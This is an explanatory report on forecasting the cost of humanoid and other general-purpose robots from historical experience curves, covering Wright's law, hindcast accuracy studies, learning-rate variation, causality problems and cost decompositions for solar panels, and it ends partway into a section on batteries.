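# Forecasting the cost of general-purpose robots from historical experience curves

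## General-purpose robots, their costs, and what an experience curve is

A general-purpose robot is meant to do many different physical tasks without being rebuilt for each one. Several companies now sell early versions, most of them humanoids, which have a roughly human shape, usually with two arms and two legs. How much physical work these robots take over from people will depend partly on their future cost. Today's costs are a weak guide to that, because manufacturers have built only tens of thousands of humanoids so far. Many products become cheaper as factories make more of them. An experience curve describes this by relating a product's unit cost, which is what the maker spends to produce one, to the total number of units ever made. Forecasters have drawn such curves for solar panels, batteries and industrial robots, and some now use them to predict what a humanoid will cost.

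### Kinds of robot

Most robots that do useful factory work today are arms. The International Organization for Standardization's draft robotics vocabulary (ISO, 2025) defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with three or more programmable axes. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, when factories installed more than 600,000. They are multipurpose in that the same model of arm can weld car doors or stack boxes, but an engineer must first fit the right tool to its wrist, write a program for the task and arrange for the work to arrive within reach. A general-purpose robot would have to work without most of that preparation.

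A wheeled robot with arms, or mobile manipulator, can travel to the work, though it needs fairly smooth floors. Four-legged robots (quadrupeds) cope better with stairs and rough ground, but most carry cameras and sensors rather than arms. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) attribute the growth in quadruped sales to inspection, security and surveillance. They put 2025 output at about 81,000 quadrupeds and 16,000 humanoids.

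People have built homes, workshops and tools to suit their own bodies, so a robot with a human shape could, as IFR argues, have an advantage there. That shape also adds to the robot's cost, because a machine on two legs needs many powered joints just to stand and walk.

### The main parts

An actuator moves each powered joint. It usually combines an electric motor, a reducer, a position sensor and a controller. Motors spin fast but with little turning force, so the reducer, a set of precision gears, lowers the speed and raises the force, which lets a small motor lift a heavy limb. A humanoid typically contains 20 to 40 reducers, by Denain and Rivière's count. The rest of the machine consists of a frame, bearings, wiring, a battery, a computer, cameras and other sensors, and sometimes hands. For example, according to its published specification, the G1 humanoid from Unitree, a robot maker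 in Hangzhou, China, has 23 joints (12 of them in the legs), a lithium battery that lasts about two hours, an eight-core processor, a depth camera, a laser scanner and four microphones. The standard G1 has no working fingers, and a three-fingered hand is available only as an option on the developer version.

### List prices in late 2026

Unitree and 1X, a company in Palo Alto, California, publish dollar prices for their humanoids. The table draws on Unitree's product pages and online shop, and on 1X's launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025).

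| Robot | List price | Size | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree R1 AIR | $4,900 | 123 cm, 27 kg | 20 joints, no hands, about 1 hour of battery life |
| Unitree R1 | $5,900 | 123 cm, 29 kg | 26 joints, no hands, about 1 hour of battery life |
| Unitree G1 | $13,500 | 132 cm, 35 kg | 23 joints, no hands, about 2 hours of battery life |
| 1X NEO | $20,000, or $499 a month | 30 kg | Home robot with 22 degrees of freedom in its hands |
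| Unitree H2 | $29,900 | 180 cm | Full-size body with 31 degrees of freedom |

Unitree's prices exclude tax and delivery. Its shop lists shipping for an R1 at $300 to $1,200, which adds 6% to 24% to the price of the cheapest model. According to the shop, only the developer ("EDU") version lets the buyer write new software for the robot. The company's product pages give no price for that version, so the list does not show what a laboratory would pay for a robot it can program. The H2 was out of stock in Unitree's shop in August 2026.

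Prices within China vary more widely. Blue Insect Embodied launched a modular humanoid from 9,800 yuan (about $1,400), according to TechNode's *Blue Insect Embodied launches modular Mantis Standard humanoid robot from RMB 9,800* (2026). The Shenzhen maker UBTECH charges 880,000 to 990,000 yuan for the U1 Ultra, its most expensive lifelike humanoid, according to Gasgoo's *Starting from 119,800 yuan, UBTECH UWORLD U1 full-channel orders exceed 10,000* (2026). That is a roughly hundredfold range among products called humanoids. Within UBTECH's series, the entry price of 119,800 yuan buys what UBTECH (2026) calls a "semi-torso edition", while the cheapest full-body model costs 169,800 yuan.

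The cheapest models are small, and the R1 and the standard G1 can each hold about 2 kg per arm. Denain and Rivière judge that most humanoid purchases so far have been for research or marketing, because the machines cannot yet do much useful work. Unitree advises individual customers to understand the limits of humanoids before buying one. A $4,900 price is therefore good evidence about the cost of a small walking machine with motors and a battery, but much weaker evidence about the cost of a machine that could replace a warehouse worker.

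### Wright's law

Wright's law is the claim that unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Cumulative production means all the units made up to a given date, as opposed to the output of a single year. As a formula:

C(Q) = C₀ (Q / Q₀)^(−b)

An experience curve gives the cost of a unit as C(Q) = C₀ × (Q/Q₀)^(−b), where Q is cumulative production, C₀ is the unit cost at some starting level of cumulative production, Q₀, and b is a constant that sets how steeply the cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the unit cost by 2^(−b). The learning rate is the percentage by which the cost falls with each doubling, 1 − 2^(−b). On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, the curve is a straight line with a slope of −b.

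Suppose a company has made 1,000 units of a product, the latest unit cost $1,000, and the learning rate is 20%. Then 2^(−b) is 0.8 and b is about 0.32. Each doubling of cumulative production cuts the unit cost by 20%, so after ten doublings a unit costs $1,000 × 0.8¹⁰, or about $107. The last column of the table shows how long the company would take to reach each result if it kept making 1,000 units a year.

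| Doublings | Units made so far | Unit cost | Years at 1,000 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 2,000 | $800 | 1 |
| 2 | 4,000 | $640 | 3 |
| 3 | 8,000 | $512 | 7 |
| 5 | 32,000 | $328 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024,000 | $107 | 1,023 |

Early doublings come quickly because cumulative production is still small. At constant annual output, the first doubling takes one year and the tenth takes 512. The dollar savings also shrink, from $200 at the first doubling to $27 at the tenth. Doublings continue at a regular pace only if output grows. A company that doubled its output every year would also double its cumulative production about once a year.

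Humanoids and industrial robots are at opposite ends of this scale. Denain and Rivière estimate that humanoid output doubled every six months between 2022 and 2025. If it had grown at that pace from the start, cumulative output would have reached about 21,000 humanoids by the end of 2025, and another year at the same pace would double it twice more. (They think the pace is probably anomalous, since the base is tiny and most buyers are not using the robots for work.) The 5 million industrial robots now in use are fewer than the number ever built, so at 600,000 a year cumulative output would take more than eight years to double. The same learning rate would therefore reduce humanoid costs steeply and industrial arm costs only slightly over the same period.

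The outcome is also very sensitive to the learning rate. After ten doublings, the invented product costs $349 at a rate of 10% and $28 at a rate of 30%, so even small errors in estimating the rate matter. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* contains one. It describes how the price of solar panels fell from $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, while cumulative capacity rose from 0.3 to 578,553 megawatts, or about 20.9 doublings. A note to the article calculates a learning rate of 19.3% from these figures, but the correct rate is about 24%, because each doubling divided the price by about 1.31. The note mistakenly uses 0.31 as the exponent b. At 19.3%, the 2019 price would have been about $1.20, three times the real one. The article's headline rate of 20% is an average over many published studies, which use different data and periods, so 20% and 24% can both be reasonable summaries of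 solar power. They would still give very different forecasts over twenty doublings.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested Wright's law on 62 technologies against a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year regardless of production, and Goddard's law, in which cost depends on the scale of current annual output. The choice of law matters for robots because, under Wright's law, humanoids become cheap only if somebody buys the expensive ones first, so buyers can't all wait for prices to fall as they could under Moore's law.

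### Wright's study of aircraft

Wright's law is named after Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, who published "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes" in 1936. His conjecture concerned only the cost of a given model of airplane at a given plant, according to Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, reports that military buyers had already been using the idea for at least a decade, and that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve.

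Wright's measure was narrow too. *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, a study of later work on the subject, describes it as the cumulative average labour cost, which is the average over every airplane built so far. This average lags behind the cost of the latest unit. If it follows the formula above with b at 0.32, the newest airplane costs about 32% less than the average, although both fall by the same percentage with each doubling.

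Later research on fighters, bombers and transport planes regularly found a slope of about 80% (Hirschmann 1964). In this older terminology, an "80% curve" is one on which 80% of the cost remains after a doubling, so its learning rate is 20%. Bruce Henderson then extended the idea from labour to all costs, including purchased parts, and this wider version became the experience curve (Baudin 2011). Applying it to humanoids stretches Wright's finding much further, to an industry of many companies whose designs change every year or two.

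### Unit cost, price and the cost of an hour's work

Forecasts of robot costs often switch between quantities that can change independently. Unit cost is what the maker spends per robot. Few makers publish it, and the word "cost" in news reports often means something else. In August 2026 the Shenzhen company EngineAI said that the cost of a humanoid able to do practical tasks had fallen below 100,000 yuan (about $14,500), according to TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026). That wording alone doesn't make clear whether the company meant its own expense or the customer's.

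Price is what the buyer pays, and it can differ greatly from unit cost. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, estimates that Unitree's gross margin on the G1, the share of the price left after production costs, is 67%. Prices also change for reasons unrelated to production. In June 2026 Unitree cut the R1's starting price in China from 39,900 to 29,900 yuan (Xinhua, *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable*, 2026). Cheaper parts could explain this 25% cut, but so could a decision to accept a lower margin to win more customers.

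Researchers who fit experience curves often have only price records, and Nagy and colleagues accepted either price or cost in their data. Using price in place of cost is harmless if margins stay constant, but otherwise it can create a false trend. For example, if a maker cut its price from $10,000 to $8,000 over one doubling of cumulative production while its unit cost stayed at $5,000, its learning rate would be 20% measured by price and zero measured by cost.

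The cost of an hour of useful work is the figure that matters for forecasting when machines will take over physical work. It is the total cost of the purchase, repairs, electricity and any human supervision, divided by the hours of useful work the robot does. Fortune (2025) compared NEO's $20,000 price with a housekeeper who charges up to $220 a visit, and noted that weekly visits would add up to the same sum in under two years. That comparison works only if NEO gets as much done in a week as the housekeeper does in one visit. For chores that NEO does not know, 1X also offers sessions in which an employee supervises the robot remotely, and the comparison leaves out the cost of that employee's time.

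Hours of use can matter more than the purchase price. Ignoring all other expenses, a $20,000 robot that lasts three years costs about $6.40 per hour of useful work if it works 20 hours a week, and about $25.60 if it works five. Even at half the price, the robot working five hours a week would cost about $12.80 an hour. If a robot takes twice as long as a person to do a task, replacing an hour of human work costs twice the robot's hourly figure.

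An experience curve can forecast at most the first cost in that sum, the cost of building the machine. It may not forecast even that, because most technologies do not follow Wright's law. Our World in Data notes that the prices of bicycles, fridges and coal power plants have not fallen exponentially with production. A forecast therefore needs evidence on whether humanoids will follow Wright's law, as solar panels have, how large their learning rate will be if it is steady, and whether a cheaper robot will make an hour of work cheaper.

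## How accurately experience curves have predicted costs in other industries

Solar panels alone are a weak test of Wright's law, because people choose them as an example partly because they fit the curve well. A stronger test covers many products and uses hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data up to a past year, forecasting later costs and comparing the forecasts with the actual costs. Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute and Oxford have published three such tests since 2013, each covering between 51 and 62 technologies.

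### Six formulas and 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues looked for every product with at least ten unbroken years of data on both production and cost (or price). They found 62, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy technologies and a few foods. The longest record covered 39 years.

They tested six formulas: the laws of Wright, Moore and Goddard; Wright's law with a one-year delay; a formula that combined cumulative and annual production; and one from the economist William Nordhaus that combined cumulative production and time. For each product, they ran hindcasts from every possible starting year to every later year. They dropped the Nordhaus formula because it fitted past costs well but gave large and erratic forecast errors. With so little data, a formula with more adjustable parameters tends to fit random variation in past costs. The other five formulas produced 37,745 forecast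 errors.

Those five did about equally well. Nagy and colleagues measured each error as the gap between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs. The square root of this gap started at 0.16 to 0.19 and grew by about 0.025 a year. A typical forecast was therefore off by about 10% after one year, by a factor of 1.5 after ten years (a product forecast to cost $100 might cost $150 or $67) and by a factor of nearly 3 after twenty.

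Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts overall, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law was less accurate over short periods. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between products as between laws. Forecasts were especially accurate for beer, sodium and aluminium, whose costs fell by only 1% to 4% a year.

### Why Wright's and Moore's laws are hard to tell apart

Sahal explained the near-tie in 1979. Suppose that cost falls at a constant rate μ each year and that cumulative production grows at a constant rate g:

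C(t) = C₀ e^(−μt)

Q(t) = Q₀ e^(gt)

The production equation gives t = ln(Q/Q₀)/g. Substituting this into the cost equation gives:

C = C₀ (Q/Q₀)^(−μ/g)

If a product's cost falls at a steady rate μ while its output grows at a steady rate g, its cost will appear to obey Wright's law with b = μ/g, even if production has nothing to do with the decline. For solar panels, μ is 0.121 and g is 0.318, so b should be 0.38. Estimating b directly from costs and production also gives 0.38, which corresponds to a learning rate of 23%.

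Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production grew roughly exponentially for almost every product, partly because a running total smooths out good and bad years. For example, the yearly growth of magnesium output had a standard deviation of about 63%, compared with only 21% for cumulative output.

The two laws give different forecasts when production growth changes. If the growth rate of solar power halved, Wright's law would predict that panel prices fall by about 6% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 11%. Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to test which law does better, but solar power may soon provide one. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) calculates that solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036 if they kept growing at current rates, so their growth must slow before then. Its median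 forecast for solar electricity in 2050 is $8 per megawatt-hour under Moore's law, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible rates of construction.

The same problem will arise sooner for humanoids, because their output has recently doubled about every six months and cannot keep growing that fast for long. When that growth slows, forecasts from the two laws will diverge, and which one to trust depends on whether production causes the decline in cost.

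### Cost as a random walk

Nagy and colleagues fitted a trend line through all the past data, which distorted their forecast for solar electricity. Prices had recently risen above the line, so the forecast began with a sudden drop back to it.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a random walk with drift instead. The logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant amount (the drift) plus a random shock. A price rise caused by a shortage therefore raises the whole forecast, because the model doesn't assume that cost will return to its earlier trend. Since shocks accumulate, the model can be used to calculate how fast uncertainty should grow.

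"How predictable is technological progress?" tested its model with 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each based on only six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time about as the model predicted once it was corrected for persistent shocks. A year in which costs rise more than expected tends to be followed by another, and without this persistence the model predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. For a product with yearly shocks of about 7%, which is typical of these datasets, the corrected formula implies an error of roughly 11% after one year, a factor of 2 after ten years and a factor of 3.7 after twenty. These errors are larger than those Nagy and colleagues found, partly because each forecast used so few years of data.

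Farmer and Lafond also found that progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, though the data there are thin. Costs that fell faster were also less predictable. Their fitted line gives yearly shocks of about 10% for a technology whose cost falls 10% a year, and about 32% for one whose cost falls 40% a year. If humanoids become cheaper very quickly, their future cost will probably be harder to forecast than that of solar panels.

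Farmer and Lafond also forecast the cost of solar panels, and newer data can test that forecast. They expected the 2013 cost of $0.82 per watt to fall by about 10% a year, which implies about $0.30 in 2023. Their formula gives a one-standard-deviation range of roughly $0.15 to $0.62. Baumgärtner and Farmer give the 2023 cost as $260 per kilowatt in 2020 dollars, or about $0.23 per watt in 2013 dollars. The forecast was good, but a cost is likely to fall within a fourfold range, and solar panels were already known as a success when Farmer and Lafond made the forecast.

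### A formula for the error

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, extended this approach to Wright's law. They modeled the yearly change in the logarithm of cost as proportional to that year's growth in cumulative production, plus a random shock. They tested the model on 51 technologies, again with six years of data per forecast and horizons of up to 20 years. Wright's law only slightly outperformed Moore's law, and their errors were usually similar in size and direction. This contradicts an earlier test by Alberth (2008), which found experience curves far better than time trends.

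The expected squared error of a forecast, measured in logarithms of cost, is:

E² = σ² × (τ + F² / P)

Here σ is the typical size of the yearly shocks, and τ is the number of years ahead. F is the total growth in cumulative production between now and the forecast date, also in logarithms. P is the sum of the squared yearly growth figures in the past record.

The term τ comes from future shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew the learning rate exactly. The term F²/P comes from error in the estimated learning rate, which matters more the further the forecast extrapolates. P is larger when the record is long or when past growth was fast or uneven, because such a record makes it easier to estimate how cost responds to production.

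If cumulative production always grows at the same rate, F²/P simplifies to τ²/m, where m is the number of yearly changes in the record. Lafond and colleagues also allowed for persistent shocks, with a persistence value ρ of 0.19 (the average across their products). This multiplies the result by about 1.37:

E² ≈ 1.37 × σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

Solar panels have a long record of 40 yearly changes, with a σ of 0.145. If a panel costs $1.00 today and production keeps growing at its historical rate of about 32% a year (in logarithms), Wright's law gives a central forecast of $0.30 in ten years. The sum in brackets is 10 + 100/40, or 12.5, so E² is about 0.36 and E about 0.60. A 95% range extends 1.96 times E on each side of the forecast in logarithms. Dividing and multiplying $0.30 by the equivalent factor, about 3.2, gives a range of $0.09 to $0.97.

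The table repeats the calculation for shorter records and keeps everything else the same.

| Yearly changes in the record | Central forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | $0.30 | $0.09 to $0.97 |
| 10 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.32 |
| 5 | $0.30 | $0.05 to $1.84 |
| 3 | $0.30 | $0.03 to $2.66 |

When a forecast is based on 40 yearly changes, future shocks account for 80% of the squared error. When it is based on three, uncertainty about the learning rate accounts for 77%, and the forecaster cannot rule out that the product will cost more than twice as much in ten years as it does now. Published estimates of humanoid output growth start in 2022, which gives three yearly changes up to 2025.

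Even these ranges are too narrow for short records, because the formula is only approximate when m is small and treats σ as known. A forecaster with six years of data has to estimate σ from five changes. Accounting for the uncertainty in that estimate with a Student t distribution, which has wider tails, widens the range for five changes to about $0.02 to $3.90.

The formula also assumes that the forecaster knows future production. Lafond and colleagues used the actual later production in their hindcasts because they wanted to test the cost model alone, but a real forecaster has to predict sales as well. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) forecasts sales with S-curves, which rise exponentially at first and later level off. Its median forecast is that solar power will supply about 85 petawatt-hours a year by 2050, with a 90%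 range of 18 to 290. The ends of that range differ by a factor of 16, or four doublings. If cumulative production differed by the same factor, a 23% learning rate would make panels almost three times as expensive at the low end as at the high end.

### The spread of learning rates

A forecaster without a long record might borrow a learning rate from other products, but these rates vary a great deal. The table converts some of Lafond and colleagues' estimates into learning rates.

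| Product | Learning rate | Time for cumulative production to double | Yearly fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind turbines | 5% | 1.9 years | 4% |
| Primary aluminium | 13% | 7.5 years | 2% |
| Black-and-white televisions | 23% | 5.3 years | 6% |
| Solar panels | 23% | 2.2 years | 11% |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 38% | 1.1 years | 36% |
| Hard disk drives | 47% | 1.1 years | 45% |
| Neoprene rubber | 63% | 46 years | 2% |

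Televisions and solar panels had the same learning rate, but panel costs fell about twice as fast because panel production doubled more often. Wind turbine production doubled even faster than solar panel production, yet turbine costs fell only 4% a year.

The learning rate for neoprene is misleadingly high. Most records begin years after a product's launch, so Lafond and colleagues had to estimate earlier production. They assumed it had grown at the same rate as in the record. For a slow-growing product, this gives a very large starting total that takes decades to double. When a doubling takes 46 years, even a small yearly fall in cost produces a huge learning rate. The median learning rate across the 51 products is 34%, well above the often-quoted 20%, and this method of estimating earlier production is one likely reason.

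Learning rates still vary widely among products that, like robots, consist of many assembled parts. A machine that costs $1,000 today would cost about $610 after ten doublings of cumulative production at the rate for wind turbines, $78 at the rate for televisions and $2 at the rate for hard drives. Of the 51 records, 40 are for chemicals, plastics or metals, few are for assembled machines, and none is for a robot. Lafond and colleagues included cars, but used a measure of performance instead of cost.

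An alternative is to predict a technology's learning rate from its characteristics. According to the website Live in the Future, Tang, Noll and Schmidt (2026) did this for nuclear fusion plants by linking three characteristics of technologies to past learning rates and interviewing experts. They estimated a rate of 2% to 8%, while energy models and investors usually assume 8% to 20%.

### Products missing from the datasets

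Lafond and colleagues built their dataset from experience curves that other researchers had published, and they warn that it probably has a strong sample bias. People are more likely to publish a curve when costs have fallen. A product that failed after three years is unlikely to appear in the datasets, because it rarely leaves a long record and Nagy and colleagues required ten years of data.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 because their costs showed no statistically significant decline. These included crude oil, petrol, refined sugar, maize, gas pipelines and electricity from gas turbines. The cost of nuclear electricity rose by about 14% a year over its 20-year record. Coal, which Farmer and Lafond discuss separately, fluctuated in price by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend.

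They made this selection using each product's full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Someone forecasting nuclear costs in the 1960s could not have known that nuclear power would be excluded. The error formulas therefore describe how well the method works for products that turned out to improve. A forecast for a new product also has to allow for the chance that costs will not fall at all. Judging by the 13 products removed from 66, that happened to about one in five, even among those with published records.

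Other flaws in the data probably inflate the forecast errors. The television records track cost but not improvements in quality, some records use prices instead of costs, and many are short. Farmer and Lafond expect that better data would give more accurate forecasts. They add that expert judgement, the usual alternative, has its own problems. For example, forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

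### Whether learning rates stay constant

All of these methods assume that a product's rate of improvement stays the same. Farmer and Lafond tested this indirectly by varying how many years of data each forecast used. Forecast errors shrank as they lengthened the record from 4 yearly changes to 16, about as much as constant rates would imply. If rates had changed often, older data would have made forecasts worse, and short records would have done better than long ones. Fewer than a third of the products had longer records, but the results were similar with up to 35 yearly changes. The test used the yearly fall in cost, so it does not directly show that the fall per doubling of cumulative production stays constant.

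*Non-Constant Learning Rates in Retrospective Experience Curve* (2015) examined eight energy-related technologies and found that the curve bent downwards in five, which means that learning sped up. The five were two kinds of lighting ballast, two kinds of fluorescent lamp, and installed solar systems. The paper links each bend at least partly to programmes that promoted the technology. A forecast that extended the curve from before the bend would have overestimated later costs.

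Learning rates can also fall. Pratama, Gidden and colleagues (2025), in *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects on power generation technology*, attribute a substantial share of the cost declines in several power technologies to economies of scale. A learning rate estimated while plants were getting bigger might not hold once they stop growing.

According to Baumgärtner and Farmer, the rate can also fall because different parts of a product's cost follow different trends. They collected data on solar costs in 65 countries and onshore wind costs in 68, and divided the cost of electricity into equipment, installation, financing, maintenance and output. Since 1990, the cost of solar panels and the remaining costs of building a solar farm have both fallen by about 12% a year. The cost of wind turbines has fallen by about 4% a year, but the remaining costs of building a wind farm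 have not fallen. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that bigger turbines are cheaper per unit of power but harder to install. As a result, they expect wind electricity to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually to level off at around $35.

Fitting a single curve can underestimate future costs when part of the cost never falls. Suppose a product costs $100, of which $50 falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production and $50 never changes. The total falls by 10% at the first doubling but by only 5% at the sixth. A forecaster who fits a curve to the first three doublings would find a learning rate of about 9% and predict a cost of $39 after ten doublings. The real cost would be $55.

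Baumgärtner and Farmer tested their model of how countries differ from the global average. They did not test their global forecasts the same way, because two short records, one for solar and one for wind, would provide very little evidence. They rely instead on the earlier tests of other technologies.

They also compared their forecasts with about 570 projections from 13 models that climate researchers use to plan energy policy. About 85% of the solar projections were above their median forecast, mostly because many of the models started from outdated solar costs that were too high. If the starting cost is 30% too high, every later forecast on the curve is also 30% too high.

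## What makes costs fall as production grows

An experience curve describes a past correlation between cost and cumulative production. A forecast that large orders will make humanoids cheap also depends on production causing the fall in cost.

Lower costs can also increase production, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Suppose car makers develop a cheaper electric motor, and robot makers use it, cut their prices and sell more robots. A chart of robot costs against cumulative robot production would slope downwards even if nobody had learned anything from building robots. Economists call this reverse causality. A price cut made only by accepting a lower margin, as Unitree's on the R1 may have been, could produce the same pattern in prices if sales then rose.

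### Nordhaus's argument

Progress that comes with time makes the problem worse, as Nordhaus (2011), in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, shows with two equations:

p = h + b × g

g = ε × p + z

In the first, p is the yearly rate at which the price falls. It has two sources: progress unrelated to experience (h), and experience, which equals the true exponent of the curve (b) times the growth rate of production (g). In the second, production grows because the price falls and because demand would have grown anyway (z). The elasticity ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. A researcher who plots cost against cumulative production measures neither h nor b, but the ratio of p to g:

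β = p / g = (h + b × z) / (ε × h + z)

Nordhaus takes an industry with a demand elasticity (ε) of 1, independent demand growth of 4% a year and outside progress of 1% a year. If experience has no effect, the true exponent b is zero, but the researcher measures 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, which implies a learning rate of 13%. If b is 0.25, a true learning rate of 16%, the researcher measures 0.4, or 24%. The measured exponent is too high whenever ε × b is below 1, which for a b of 0.25 means any elasticity below 4.

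The error matters when production growth changes. For example, if a government bought enough units at once to raise cumulative production tenfold, the curve in Nordhaus's second case would predict a 60% fall in cost, but the cost would actually fall 44%. In the first case, the curve would predict a 37% fall, but the cost would not fall at all.

Researchers can try to separate the two effects by including both time and cumulative production in the same statistical fit. This usually fails because the two rise almost together. Nordhaus tried it on productivity in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2007. Cumulative output alone gave an exponent of 0.28, a learning rate of 18%. Adding time raised the exponent to 2.15, which would mean that costs fall by 77% with every doubling of cumulative output. Across 34 industries, his estimates with and without time had a correlation of only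 0.009.

Nordhaus's argument is slightly weaker for robots, for two reasons. He treats exponents between 0 and 0.5 as plausible, which rules out learning rates above 29%, although memory chips and hard drives have exceeded that rate for decades. He also counts research and economies of scale as progress unrelated to experience. But makers often pay for research and larger factories out of sales, so large orders would still produce some of the progress he separates from learning.

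### A wartime test

A cleaner test needs a period when production rose and fell for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found one in American military production during the Second World War. The armed forces ordered what they needed for the battlefield almost regardless of cost. Price was one of twelve criteria for placing contracts in 1940, but a shorter list issued in March 1942 put speed of delivery first and omitted price.

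Orders also rose steeply and then dropped, so experience did not grow steadily with time. Monthly output of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had fallen sharply by the following spring, yet the labour needed for each car kept falling.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer assembled three sets of data, one of them partly from a formerly classified handbook in the US National Archives. In each they fitted the equation:

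change in log cost = α + β × (change in log cumulative production)

Here α is the monthly change in cost regardless of output, and β is the effect of experience. The table shows the learning rates implied by their estimates of β, first without α in the equation and then with it.

| Data | Coverage | Learning rate without time | Learning rate with time | Share of cost decline due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
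| Labour hours per unit | 152 monthly series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 523 military products, each at two dates | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | Seven branches of the War Department, monthly | 12% | 7% | 54% |

The journal article *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) reports, as an earlier version did, that experience and time contributed about equally to the fall in costs. Once both were accounted for, the level of monthly output made almost no difference.

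The evidence for experience is strongest in the labour data, which are also the least relevant to a robot's total cost. Labour hours fell more than seven times as fast as unit costs or contract prices. One reason may be that factories were quickly installing machinery, which saves labour but costs money. An earlier study of Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards built in large numbers, had attributed most of the gain in labour productivity to added equipment. The evidence from contract prices is much weaker, because the effect of experience is not statistically significant once time is included and disappears if each branch has its own time trend. The results also depend on assumptions about how much factories had produced before the war, although no plausible assumption raised the share due to time above about 70%.

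Wartime production also differed from making robots. The government renegotiated contracts to cover proven costs plus a fair profit, so manufacturers had little to gain from cutting costs, which may have weakened the effect of experience. But factories mostly built fixed designs. Boeing had made only 134 of its 6,981 B-17 bombers when the design froze. Humanoid designs change much more often, so makers may lose some of what they learn on each one.

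The hypothetical product from the first section, which costs $1,000 and has a measured learning rate of 20%, gives a rough idea of what the wartime split would mean. If half of its measured exponent were due to the passage of time rather than production, ten quick doublings of production would lower the cost to about $328 instead of $107. The rest of the decline would come only as the years passed.

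### Where the savings in solar panels came from

The wartime data cannot show how experience lowers costs. Engineers can approach that question from the other end, by breaking a product's cost into physical quantities and working out how much each one contributed. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, did this for solar panels, whose cost fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. Their model is, in simplified form:

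cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + plant costs) / (watts per panel × yield)

Plant costs are labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment, and yield is the share of output without faults.

These quantities multiply one another, so their separate effects don't simply add up. A thinner slice of silicon, for example, saves less money once silicon is cheap. Kavlak and colleagues estimated each quantity's contribution by multiplying the average size of the costs it affects by the logarithm of the change in that quantity. Between 1980 and 2001, the share of sunlight that panels converted into electricity rose from 8% to 13%. Efficiency affects every cost, so the relevant average is that of the total cost, which was about $12.30 per watt by their method of averaging. Multiplying this by ln(13/8) gives about $6, or 24% of the $25 decline.

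| Source of the decline | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Lower silicon price | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Less silicon used | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Larger wafers (the slices of silicon that become cells) | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Higher yield | 7% | 7% | 7% |
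| Other changes in plant costs | −5% | 4% | −4% |

A typical solar panel factory's annual output grew from 1 megawatt in 1980 to 13 in 2001 and 1,000 in 2012, and factory size became the largest source of savings only after 2001. A learning rate can therefore look steady for decades while the causes of the savings change. Some sources of savings also run out. Yield, for example, had reached 95% by 2012 and cannot go above 100%.

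Kavlak and colleagues then assigned each saving to a broader cause. They counted a change as research and development if it needed a laboratory or an experimental production line, and as learning-by-doing if it came in small steps from routine manufacturing. By this classification, research and development accounted for 59% of the cost decline between 1980 and 2012, economies of scale for 22% and learning-by-doing for 7%.

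Learning on the factory floor, the original explanation for Wright's curve, was therefore responsible for only a small part of the fall in solar power's cost. Orders still mattered a great deal, because policies that enlarged the market account for about 60% of the decline through private research, scale and learning-by-doing. For this estimate, Kavlak and colleagues assume that private companies did half of the research, since they paid for about half of it, and that a growing market encouraged them to do so. If private research had achieved nothing, the figure would still be roughly a third. Up to 23% of the decline came from outside the solar industry, chiefly from chip makers, who had already learned to grow and slice silicon crystals.

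### Where the savings in batteries came from

In *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (2021), Ziegler, Song and Trancik applied the same method to small cylindrical battery cells of a standard size. They estimate that the cost fell from about $810 per kilowatt-hour in the late 1990s to about $210 in the early 2010s.

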